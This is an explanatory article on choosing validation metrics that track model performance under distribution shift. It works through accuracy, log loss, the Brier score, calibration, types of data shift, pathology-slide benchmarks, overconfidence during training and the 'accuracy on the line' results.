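# Choosing a validation metric that tracks performance on out-of-distribution data

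## What does a validation metric have to do when the data will change?

A validation metric is the score developers use to choose between versions of a machine-learning model before putting one to use. They usually compute it on data that they held back from training but that closely resemble the training data. The data the model later receives may differ, and the version with the best score may then no longer be the best one. The best metric depends on how the data change and how people will use the model's output.

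Medical images from different hospitals are a well-studied example of changing data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of 455,954 small image patches from scanned slides of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, three of which supply the training data. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and earlier work cited in *WILDS* identifies staining as the main difference between hospitals in data of this kind.

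In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) retrained the benchmark's standard network on this split. It correctly classified 96.6% of held-back patches from the three training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two unseen hospitals. In the original experiments, accuracy over ten training runs averaged 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. The difficulty of the test slides does not fully explain this gap, because when Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

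Newer models have narrowed this gap without closing it. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on many slides, with older convolutional networks. The foundation models were more robust but still lost accuracy on test data that did not resemble the training data. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 such models in which none was fully robust to differences between hospitals. One reason is that the models' internal features contain information about which hospital a slide came from. If one training hospital sends mostly tumours, its shade of stain becomes a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but less well or not at all elsewhere. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, deliberately built such correlations into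 training sets and found that the hospital information affected predictions about whole slides. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training to counter this bias raised the cross-hospital robustness score of every model tested.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, here the three training hospitals. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution. The target distribution is the one on which people will use the chosen model. Developers use training data to set a model's weights and validation data to choose among architectures, settings, or checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points of its training. They often have no labels from the target distribution. Vadlamani and colleagues assumed that they had none during training,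 so they kept the checkpoint with the best score on ID validation data.

To select a model, a validation metric only has to rank the candidates correctly (strictly, it only has to put the right one at the top). If every candidate lost exactly 20 points of accuracy at the new hospital, the validation scores would all be too high, but they would still identify the best model. Using the model can also require accurate probabilities. Suppose a laboratory counts a missed tumour as nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then send a patch to a pathologist whenever the probability of tumour, p, satisfies 9p > 1 − p, which means above 10%. That rule works only if about one in ten of the patches marked 10% contain tumour at the new hospital, which may not be true even for the best model in the pool.

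### Accuracy, log loss and Brier score

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's most probable label is correct. Log loss, also known as cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. With two classes, it can be calculated as the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of tumour and y is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue. Some papers sum over both classes, which doubles the score, and some drop a constant, but neither changes the order of models. High accuracy is good, and so are low log loss and a low Brier score.

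Take four patches and two invented models, each of which reports a probability of tumour:

| Patch | True label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tumour | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | tumour | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 3 | normal | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 4 | normal | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 50% |
| Log loss | | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Model A ranks first on accuracy, but model B ranks first on log loss and the Brier score. Nearly all of A's log loss comes from patch 4, where A gave the true label a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. The Brier score penalizes A much less because, in this form, it cannot exceed 1 on a single case, while log loss has no upper limit.

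Log loss and the Brier score share a property that accuracy lacks. Let q be the true distribution of the label Y, let p be any distribution that a model might report, and let S(p, Y) be the loss. Gruber (2024), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, gives the standard definition, under which S is proper if, for every p and q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[S(q,Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[S(p,Y)].$$

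This means that no report p has a lower expected loss than the truth q. If every other report has a higher expected loss, the score is strictly proper. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. For the Brier score with two classes, the proof is one line of algebra. If p and q now stand for the reported and true probabilities of tumour, the expected value of (p − Y)² is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest only when p = q.

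Accuracy also fails the strict test. If the true probability of tumour is 0.6, reports of 0.6 and 0.99 both count as predictions of "tumour", and both are wrong 40% of the time. Accuracy satisfies the inequality but allows ties, so a developer who selects by it has no reason to favour the truthful model. Log loss and the Brier score both favour the truthful report, with an expected log loss of 0.67 for 0.6 and 1.85 for 0.99, and expected Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.39. From here on, "proper" means strictly proper.

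### Calibration, refinement and temperature scaling

A proper score combines two kinds of error, calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error comes from probabilities that do not match observed frequencies, as when only 60% of the patches marked 0.9 contain tumour. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible recalibration, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency of tumour among the patches given that prediction. A model can have either error without the other. On a set with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the two. A model that gives every tumour patch 0.01 and every normal patch 0.99 has very poor calibration but no refinement error, because recalibrating its predictions would classify every patch correctly.

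Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. A network computes raw scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. With two classes, the first logit minus the second is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of the first class. Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by one positive number, which developers fit on held-out data. A factor below 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 and a factor above 1 moves it away, but no probability crosses 0.5, so the predicted labels and the accuracy don't change.

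For model A in the table, the best factor on those four patches is about 0.285, which turns 0.99 into 0.79 and 0.98 into 0.75 and lowers its log loss from 0.99 to 0.53. Model B's best factor barely changes its log loss, which stays at 0.60. Model A now ranks ahead of model B by log loss, although neither model has learned anything new about tumours. Four patches are far too few to fit anything on in practice, but the example shows that a comparison by log loss can depend on a fault that a single number would correct.

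### Three ways in which data change

Researchers classify changes in data by what stays fixed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) adopts a scheme from earlier work in which covariate shift changes how often each input X occurs, P(X), but not the probability of each label Y given the input, P(Y|X). This is roughly what happens when a hospital starts staining its slides darker. Images that were rare in training become common, but a pathologist would still call the same cells tumour. According to *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020), covariate shift typically arises when some kinds of input are costly or difficult to collect, so the training set cannot reproduce their true share.

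Label shift changes how often each label occurs, P(Y), but not the inputs typical of each label, P(X|Y). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the disease produces the same symptoms as before but a patient who has them is more likely to have the disease. The correct probability for an unchanged input therefore changes too. Suppose an appearance is nine times as common among tumour patches as among normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumour, a patch with that appearance has a 90% chance of containing tumour. If only 5% do, the chance is 32% by Bayes' rule. Camelyon17-WILDS excludes label shift by design, because Koh and colleagues balanced every split to equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, whereas real slides are usually far from balanced.

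In concept shift, the probability of the label given the input changes because the label's meaning, or its link to the input, has changed. The same survey of medical imaging gives the example of certain patchy opacities in chest X-rays, which might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A laboratory causes the same kind of change when it moves the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive. Unlabelled data from the new setting cannot reveal the new rule by itself, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that coping with concept shift requires another round of learning, possibly with new labels.

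### Two reasons to trust a metric

A developer might trust a validation metric because, across the candidate models, a better validation score goes with a better score on the target distribution. This monotone relation is an empirical fact about one pool of models and one pair of distributions. It may hold for one pair of hospitals and fail for the next, or hold until somebody adds a new kind of model to the pool. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such relations by training many models on one distribution, testing each on held-out data from that distribution and on data from another, and plotting the two results against each other. The two scores can also be different metrics. Whether validation log loss is a good guide to target accuracy, for example, has to be checked with data.

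The other reason is that the metric is proper. Propriety can be proved from the score itself, without a pool of models, but it applies to one distribution at a time, so a proper score computed on ID data rewards reporting the true ID probabilities. For example, on the patches with the 90% appearance, a model that reports 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.33 at the training hospital, where 0.9 is the true probability, and no other report does better. At a hospital where the true probability is 0.32, the same report has an expected log loss of 1.60, while a model that reports 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at both hospitals. A developer who chose between these two models by their ID log loss on these patches would therefore take the worse one to the second hospital.

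A metric can also rank models correctly for the target data without measuring whether their confidence is reliable. Accuracy, for example, doesn't measure whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right about 90% of the time, but in-distribution accuracy might still put a pool of models in exactly the right order.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how close a relation comes to monotone. Rank the n candidates by validation score and again by target score, and let d be the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Without ties the coefficient is

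$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Selection regret measures what a wrong choice costs. It is the target performance of the best candidate minus that of the candidate which the metric chose.

The published averages for Camelyon17-WILDS are enough to calculate both. Besides ordinary training (ERM), which minimises the average loss, Koh and colleagues tried three methods meant to help with new hospitals. CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar statistics across hospitals, IRM aims to learn features that support the same classifier at each hospital, and Group DRO concentrates training on the hospital where the model does worst.

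| Method | ID validation accuracy (rank) | Test-hospital accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 95.4% (1) | 59.5% (4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% (2) | 68.4% (2) |
| ERM | 93.2% (3) | 70.3% (1) |
| IRM | 91.6% (4) | 64.2% (3) |

The squared rank differences add up to 14, so ρ is −0.4. A developer who chose by ID accuracy would have picked CORAL, the worst of the four at the new hospital, with a regret of 10.8 points. The negative sign deserves little weight, because each figure averages ten runs that varied a good deal, and the 2.2-point ID gap between CORAL and ERM is about one standard error. The 10.8-point gap at the test hospital is more than three times its standard error. It is safer to conclude that the methods performed about equally at the training hospitals but very differently at the new one.

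With only four candidates, the results also depend heavily on which models are included. Removing CORAL changes ρ to +0.5 and reduces the regret to 1.9 points, even though the metric and both sets of hospitals stay the same. A larger pool gives more reliable evidence about the same dataset. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the test hospital. ID accuracy gives no basis for choosing among those models, and an unlucky choice could lower accuracy at the test hospital by about 45 points.

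## Why can a falling validation loss come with a rising target loss?

Expected log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, so a fall in validation log loss means the model's predictions have moved closer to the true probabilities for the validation data. This property doesn't determine which of two imperfect models will do better when the labels come from a different distribution, and in practice every candidate model is imperfect.

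Writing out the expected loss makes the gap visible. Let P(x) be the share of cases with input x, let q(x) be the true label distribution for that input, and let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the reports of two models. As Berta and colleagues set out, the expected loss on one input is the loss of a truthful report plus a divergence d(p, q), the extra loss for reporting p instead of q. For log loss the divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the labels, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the two-class Brier score it is (p − q)². The loss of a truthful report is the same for every model, so it drops out when we subtract one model's expected loss from the other's:

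$$\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl[d(p_1(x),q(x)) - d(p_2(x),q(x))\bigr].$$

Model 1 is better when this sum is negative. The sum depends partly on q(x) and P(x), which are properties of the data rather than the models, and a change in either can flip its sign. Covariate shift changes only P(x). Under covariate shift, a model that predicts q(x) exactly for every input cannot be overtaken, because its divergence is zero everywhere, but any other model can be. The next two examples use invented numbers; the first changes q(x) and the second changes P(x).

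### Confidence that suits only the familiar data

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network reduces each input to a single number u. On ID data, u is normally distributed with mean 1.5y and variance 1. On the target data, the mean halves to 0.75y and the variance stays at 1, perhaps because the new hospital's stain makes tumour and normal tissue look more alike. The model gives the label +1 a probability p whose log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal s times u, where the positive number s sets the model's confidence. The predicted label depends only on the sign of u, so accuracy is 93.3% on ID data and 77.3% on the target data for any s.

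Bayes' rule gives the best s. With equally likely labels, the true log-odds of +1 are the logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities. If their means are m and −m and both have variance v, then

$$\ln\frac{\exp\!\left(-(u-m)^2/2v\right)}{\exp\!\left(-(u+m)^2/2v\right)} = \frac{2m}{v}\,u.$$

A model with s = 2m/v therefore gives the true probability for every u, and because log loss is strictly proper, every other s has a higher expected loss. This is the one-dimensional case of a formula that Berta and colleagues use for Gaussian data. The best s is 2 × 1.5 / 1 = 3 on ID data and 1.5 on the target, so a case with u = 1 has a 95% chance of being positive at the training hospitals but only an 82% chance at the new one.

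| s | ID log loss | Target log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.212 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.550 |
| 6 | 0.213 | 0.868 |

If two checkpoints of one training run have s = 1.5 and s = 3, a developer who goes by validation log loss will keep the later one, whose loss is 22% lower on ID data but 17% higher on the target. Accuracy can't distinguish the two checkpoints because they predict the same labels. Expected log loss is a convex function of s, with its minimum at s = 3 on ID data and at s = 1.5 on the target, so any increase in s between 1.5 and 3 lowers the ID loss and raises the target loss. Below 1.5 both losses fall as s grows, and above 3 both rise. By s = 6 the target loss has passed 0.693, the loss of a model that assigns 50% to every case, although the predicted labels are still right 77.3% of the time. Fitting s again on labelled target data (recalibration) would reverse the entire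 increase in target loss, but a developer choosing among checkpoints often has no such data.

More generally, suppose the shift multiplies the mean of u by a and its standard deviation by g. The best s on the target is then 2am/(g²v), which is a/g² times the best s on ID data. In the example, a is ½ and g is 1. Extra noise also lowers the best s. If the standard deviation grows by half and the mean stays the same, the best s falls to 44% of its value on ID data.

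It would be wrong to conclude that harder data always call for less confidence. Accuracy depends on a/g, whereas the right confidence depends on a/g². With a = 0.4 and g = 0.5, accuracy falls from 93.3% to 88.5%, yet the best s rises from 3 to 4.8, because the scores have shrunk along with the noise. A model tuned to the ID data would then be too timid on the target, and raising s towards 3 would improve both losses. So the conflict needs a to be smaller than g², and a drop in accuracy alone doesn't tell a developer whether that holds. (A Gaussian model with the same two scalings is also behind a theorem by Miller and colleagues on when ID and OOD accuracy follow a linear trend.)

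### Rare inputs that become common

In the other illustration, the probability of each label given the input stays fixed, and only the mix of inputs changes. Inputs fall into two regions. Region A, say patches with the usual pale stain, makes up 90% of the ID data but 10% of the target data. Region B, patches with a dark stain, makes up the rest of each.

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | ID loss | Target loss |
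|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Model 1 has the lower ID loss but more than three times the target loss. If Model 2 is an early checkpoint and Model 1 a later one from the same run, then training has cut the loss in A by 0.1 and raised it in B by 0.7. A makes up 90% of the ID data, so validation loss falls by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.02. B makes up 90% of the target data, so target loss rises by 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.62. This can happen when a network comes to depend on a shortcut feature, because it does a little better on the many ID examples where the shortcut works and much worse on the few where it does not.

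The two models tie when region A makes up 87.5% of the data. It makes up 90% of the validation set, so even a small shift towards dark stains would reverse the ranking. The same reversal would occur if the entries in the table were Brier scores or error rates instead of log losses, so choosing by accuracy would also select the wrong model. Importance weighting would help, provided that the developer can estimate the weights. It averages the same losses but weights each validation case by how common its kind is in the target data relative to the validation data.

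### How confidence grows during training

The Gaussian example treated s as a setting, but nobody sets it directly in a neural network, and training tends to increase it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, to a tenth. Test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%.

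In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly all of its training images correctly can still lower the training log loss by making its predictions more confident. It then becomes more confident on new images too, including some that it classifies wrongly. On the same dataset, they found that calibration worsened as networks became deeper or wider, and when training used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They described these as associations, not causes.

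Later that year, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved how this happens in a much simpler model, a linear classifier trained on separable data. Data is separable if some linear classifier can label every training example correctly. Doubling the weights of such a classifier doubles the log-odds it gives to each correct label, so the training loss falls. The weights can always be doubled again, so no finite set of weights is best. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, therefore makes them grow without limit.

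After t steps the weights are approximately ŵ ln t, where ŵ is a fixed vector pointing in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The direction of the weights gradually settles, while their length keeps growing slowly, doubling between a thousand steps and a million. This length corresponds to s in the Gaussian example.

When the classifier gets a new case wrong, a longer weight vector makes the error more confident. If the log-odds are large, the log loss on that error is roughly their size, so it also grows like ln t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues conclude that if the final direction misclassifies even one validation example, validation loss must eventually rise, and it can do so while classification error is still falling. In the Gaussian example, the target loss starts rising at s = 1.5, whereas the ID loss starts rising at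 s = 3. Once s is large, each further unit adds about 0.029 to the ID log loss and 0.131 to the target log loss, about four and a half times as much. A developer who stops at the lowest ID validation loss has therefore trained past the point where the target loss was lowest.

The theorem covers linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, and it extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as when training adjusts a single layer. In the paper's test, the widely used optimiser Adam did not converge to the same direction. Still, when Soudry and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten classes, it behaved much as the theory would suggest. Between epoch 50 and the end, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation loss rose from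 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

They concluded that developers should use classification error to decide when to stop training, and wrote that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse. That is right for someone who uses only the predicted labels, but the laboratory in the previous section refers a patch to a pathologist whenever the predicted probability of tumour passes 10%. If the model overconfidently predicts 2% for a patch with a real 15% risk, the laboratory misses a referral, and log loss is at least sensitive to that error.

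Recent training runs on different tasks show the same pattern. The best-replicated case is *Switchcraft* (2026), which trained a classifier 20 times from different random starts to direct each request to a suitable language model. Validation loss reached its lowest point, 0.303 on average, at epochs 4 to 5 and then rose. Micro-F1, a score that penalises both missed and false labels, still rose slightly over epochs 7 to 12, to a plateau of about 0.91. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) trained a Turkish language model to detect stigmatising text about stuttering. Its validation loss also began to rise after the first few epochs, without a matching fall in macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

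*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (Erkek, Balci and Halay, 2026) reports validation loss and accuracy at each epoch for one small network. From epoch 6 to epoch 9, validation loss rose by 46%, from 0.773 to 1.126, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.6%. The network misclassified about a quarter of the images throughout. If the loss on the other three quarters had stayed the same, the network would have had to cut the probability it gave the true label of each misclassified image to roughly a quarter of its earlier value to produce the whole increase. Erkek and colleagues recommend stopping near the lowest validation loss, the opposite of Soudry's conclusion. In their run, that rule would have picked epoch 4, with an accuracy of 73.7%, over epoch 6, where accuracy was 1.1 points higher and the loss only 0.0015 higher. A single run with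 5,000 validation images doesn't give much support to either rule.

Rising confidence isn't always this harmless. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked several language models through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). For a large share of the samples, the average log probability that the models assigned to their own outputs rose from epoch to epoch, while the quality of those outputs often fell. Confidence scores based on the consistency of repeated outputs tended to be too low instead, so the problem lies partly in how one measures confidence.

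A rise in log loss can also hide an improvement that has little to do with calibration. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes language models whose validation loss rose while their accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving. Validation loss measures the absolute probability of the correct text, but a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a lower loss than the others, and that difference kept widening. If the loss on the right answer rises from 2 to 3 while the loss on the nearest wrong one rises from 2.5 to 5, log loss gets worse, but the gap grows from 0.5 to 2 and the model picks the right answer more reliably.

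The classifier runs above, from Guo's to Erkek's, all compare loss with accuracy on data that resemble the training data. They are good evidence that confidence grows faster than accuracy during training, but they don't directly show that the target loss starts to rise while validation loss is still falling. The Gaussian example gives an argument for this, which holds only where the shift weakens the model's scores enough (a < g²).

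### Why a few confident errors can dominate

The log loss on an error made with confidence c is −ln(1 − c), which is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and 6.9 at 99.9%. Moving from 90% to 99.9% therefore adds 4.6 to the loss on an error but saves only 0.104 on a correct prediction. This lowers the average loss only if the model is right at least about 44 times for every error.

Suppose a two-class model makes every prediction with confidence 0.9 and, after more training, makes every prediction with confidence 0.999. At both stages, it is wrong on 2% of ID cases and 10% of target cases.

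| Confidence | ID log loss | Target log loss | ID Brier score | Target Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.149 | 0.325 | 0.026 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.139 | 0.692 | 0.020 | 0.100 |

Both scores improve on ID data and worsen on the target, but target log loss more than doubles, while the target Brier score rises by 11%. At 0.999 confidence, the 2% of ID cases that are wrong account for 99% of the ID log loss and nearly all of the ID Brier score. Under the Brier score, however, the penalty for each error is already close to its maximum, so raising confidence further barely changes it.

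The same happens in the Gaussian example. As s goes from 1.5 to 3, the ID Brier score improves from 0.057 to 0.049, while the target Brier score worsens from 0.155 to 0.166, a rise of 7% compared with 17% for log loss. If s kept growing, the Brier score would level off at the error rate, 0.067 on ID data and 0.227 on the target, while log loss would grow without bound. A bounded score therefore limits how much overconfidence can worsen the target score. Selecting by Brier score still gives the same wrong checkpoint in both examples, because the Brier score, like log loss, is proper for the ID data.

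There is some evidence that a few extreme cases do drive up validation loss in practice. *Learning from few examples* (2022) trained networks on small sets of retinal photographs to predict a person's sex, and validation log loss rose for most of training. The paper suggested that the rise came from a handful of confident mistakes, which log loss penalizes without limit. When a loss function without this unlimited penalty was used instead, validation loss fell along with training loss, as that explanation predicted. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Venter and colleagues that also traced rising validation loss to a small subset of samples with extremely large losses.

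Apicella and colleagues tested whether a bounded validation score picks better checkpoints. They trained networks for a fixed number of epochs and used each of several validation scores to select one checkpoint per run. They then measured how far that checkpoint's test accuracy fell short of the best in the same run, as a fraction of the best accuracy. This is relative selection regret, although measured on ID test data. To capture the bad cases, they report the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which only one run in twenty exceeds.

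For image networks trained with log loss, choosing by validation log loss gave a 95th-percentile shortfall of 18.3%. PolyLoss, which adds a small term to log loss and is also unbounded, gave 15.5%. C-Loss, a bounded score in which the penalty for an error flattens out, gave 1.6%, close to the 1.8% from choosing by validation accuracy. So far, these results are what one would expect if a few extreme errors were distorting the unbounded scores.

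The order changed on 26 tabular datasets with small networks, where C-Loss had the largest shortfall at 19.3%, compared with 12.5% for log loss, 10.5% for PolyLoss and 10.4% for accuracy. The image and tabular experiments differ in data type, network size and training length, so it is hard to say which of these is responsible. Bounding the score is not a general solution, at least for choosing by accuracy. Berta and colleagues argue more narrowly that the Brier score is a reasonable stopping rule for developers who don't want to recalibrate the model after every epoch, because it reacts less than log loss to sudden swings in calibration error during training.

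## Which metrics keep their ranking of models on new data?

Among metrics computed on ID data, accuracy has the best record of predicting which model will be most accurate on new data. Much of the evidence comes from three large experiments published between 2021 and 2023, each involving thousands of trained models. In the one experiment that compared the metrics directly, log loss and calibration error predicted this less well. Overall accuracy can still mislead developers, particularly when they care most about the group of cases on which the model does worst.

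### How accuracy came to be trusted

Older theory gave little reason to expect accuracy to work. Its typical result limits the difference between a model's accuracy on two distributions, D and D′:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D,D'),$$

where d is some distance between the distributions. If d is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any accuracy from 70% to 100% on the new data, and a model with 85% could have anything from 65% to 100%. Either model could win.

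Experiments then showed a much more regular pattern, with accuracy on new test sets rising almost perfectly in line with accuracy on the old ones across many networks. Researchers built the new sets for well-known image collections by following the original procedures as closely as they could. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 recreate CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-V2 recreates ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Small differences in the process still made the new images harder, and a standard network loses 8 to 9 points of accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

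Miller and colleagues tested how far this pattern extends on more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern convolutional networks. They made about 100,000 evaluations, including those of checkpoints. After a transformation explained below, they fitted a straight line to each plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy and calculated R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

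| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB, computer-rendered objects | new background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
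| iWildCam wildlife photographs, pretrained models | new camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

This finding, known as accuracy on the line, also applies to checkpoints saved during training. When Miller and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 networks after each of 350 epochs, the checkpoints moved along the same line as the other models, with an R² of 0.99. Changing the model's size, the optimiser's settings or the amount of training data also moved models along the line without shifting it. On data like these, the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy should also be one of the best on the new data.

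The wildlife results use macro-F1 rather than accuracy, so every species has equal weight. The trend is weaker here, but some of the 182 classes have ten or fewer test photographs, so each model's score is uncertain. Pretrained models and models trained from scratch also follow different lines, so one of each can have the same in-distribution score but different scores at new locations. The evidence for macro-F1 is therefore encouraging for comparing pretrained models with each other, but weak for other comparisons.

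### Why the probit transform straightens the trend

The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose that a change in the data halves every model's probit:

| ID accuracy | Probit | Half the probit | Accuracy on new data |
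|---|---|---|---|
| 69.1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 59.9% |
| 84.1% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 69.1% |
| 93.3% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 77.3% |
| 97.7% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 84.1% |

Between the first two rows, ID accuracy rises by 15.0 points and accuracy on the new data rises by 9.3. Between the last two rows, ID accuracy rises by only 4.4 points, but accuracy on the new data rises by 6.8. These models lie on a curve that gets steeper on ordinary axes, and on a straight line with slope ½ on probit axes. A straight line on ordinary axes couldn't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

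For CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2, the transform raises R² from 0.98 to 1.0 after rounding. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), does equally well. Both transforms increase with p, so they never change the order of the models. A developer who only wants to pick the best model can ignore them, but they help predict how much OOD accuracy a given ID improvement will bring.

### A theorem that produces the line

Miller and colleagues also proved that a simple kind of shift leads to this trend. The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the d-dimensional input x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. On the new data, μ becomes aμ + bΔ and σ becomes gσ, where a, b and g are positive constants and Δ is a vector of length 1 in a uniformly random direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx.

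The theorem requires θ to be independent of Δ, which is true of any classifier trained only on ID data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta))-\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(\theta))\right| \le \frac{b}{g\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the classifier is right when yθᵀx is positive. This quantity is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, so the probit of the accuracy is the signal-to-noise ratio θᵀμ/(‖θ‖σ). The shift multiplies this ratio by a/g, the slope of the line, which is the same for every classifier. If a/g is ½, every classifier loses accuracy as in the table above, and their order stays the same.

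The shift also adds b/(gσ) times θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, which measures how closely the random direction aligns with the classifier's weights. This term differs between classifiers, so it scatters them around the line. But in a high number of dimensions d, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and their alignment is typically about 1/√d. With b = 0.5, g = 1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound in 100,000 dimensions, the number in Miller and colleagues' simulation, is 0.0043 probits, or about a tenth of a percentage point for a model near 85% accuracy. In 100 dimensions it is 0.136 probits, or about three points, which is enough to change the order of similar models.

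Real photographs don't satisfy these strong assumptions. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line although the theorem doesn't cover them, which suggests that linearity matters less than the other conditions. The independence of θ and Δ is harder to drop. A change that removes a shortcut feature acts on a direction the classifiers have learned to use, so there is no reason to expect the extra term to be small.

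### Why the theorem does not extend to log loss

Accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, because doubling θ leaves θᵀμ/(‖θ‖σ) unchanged. Log loss does depend on it, because the length sets the model's confidence. The previous section's Gaussian example is a case of the theorem's shift without the random term, so accuracy follows the trend perfectly. Yet the model with s = 6 had nearly twice the target log loss of the model with s = 1.5, even though their ID log losses were almost the same.

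Real networks in a pool usually differ both in how well they separate the classes and in how confident they are. Two models can therefore reach the same ID log loss with different combinations of separation and confidence, and a shift that changes how confident a model should be will affect them differently.

Miller and colleagues report trends for accuracy, accuracy in the worst-performing region and macro-F1, which all lie between 0 and 1, as the probit transform requires. Log loss has no upper limit, so the transform can't be applied to it, and their results don't show whether it also follows a trend.

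### What the trend is worth when the candidates are close

R² depends on how widely the models in a pool differ in accuracy. Suppose the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05 probits, a little over one point of accuracy near 85%. If their positions along the line have a standard deviation of 0.7 probits, R² is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.05²), or 0.995. If a developer has discarded the weak models and the remaining positions have a standard deviation of only 0.05 probits, R² falls to 0.5, although the relation hasn't changed. The published values come from pools that include simple classifiers that work directly on pixels, so they overstate how well ID accuracy will separate a handful of good networks.

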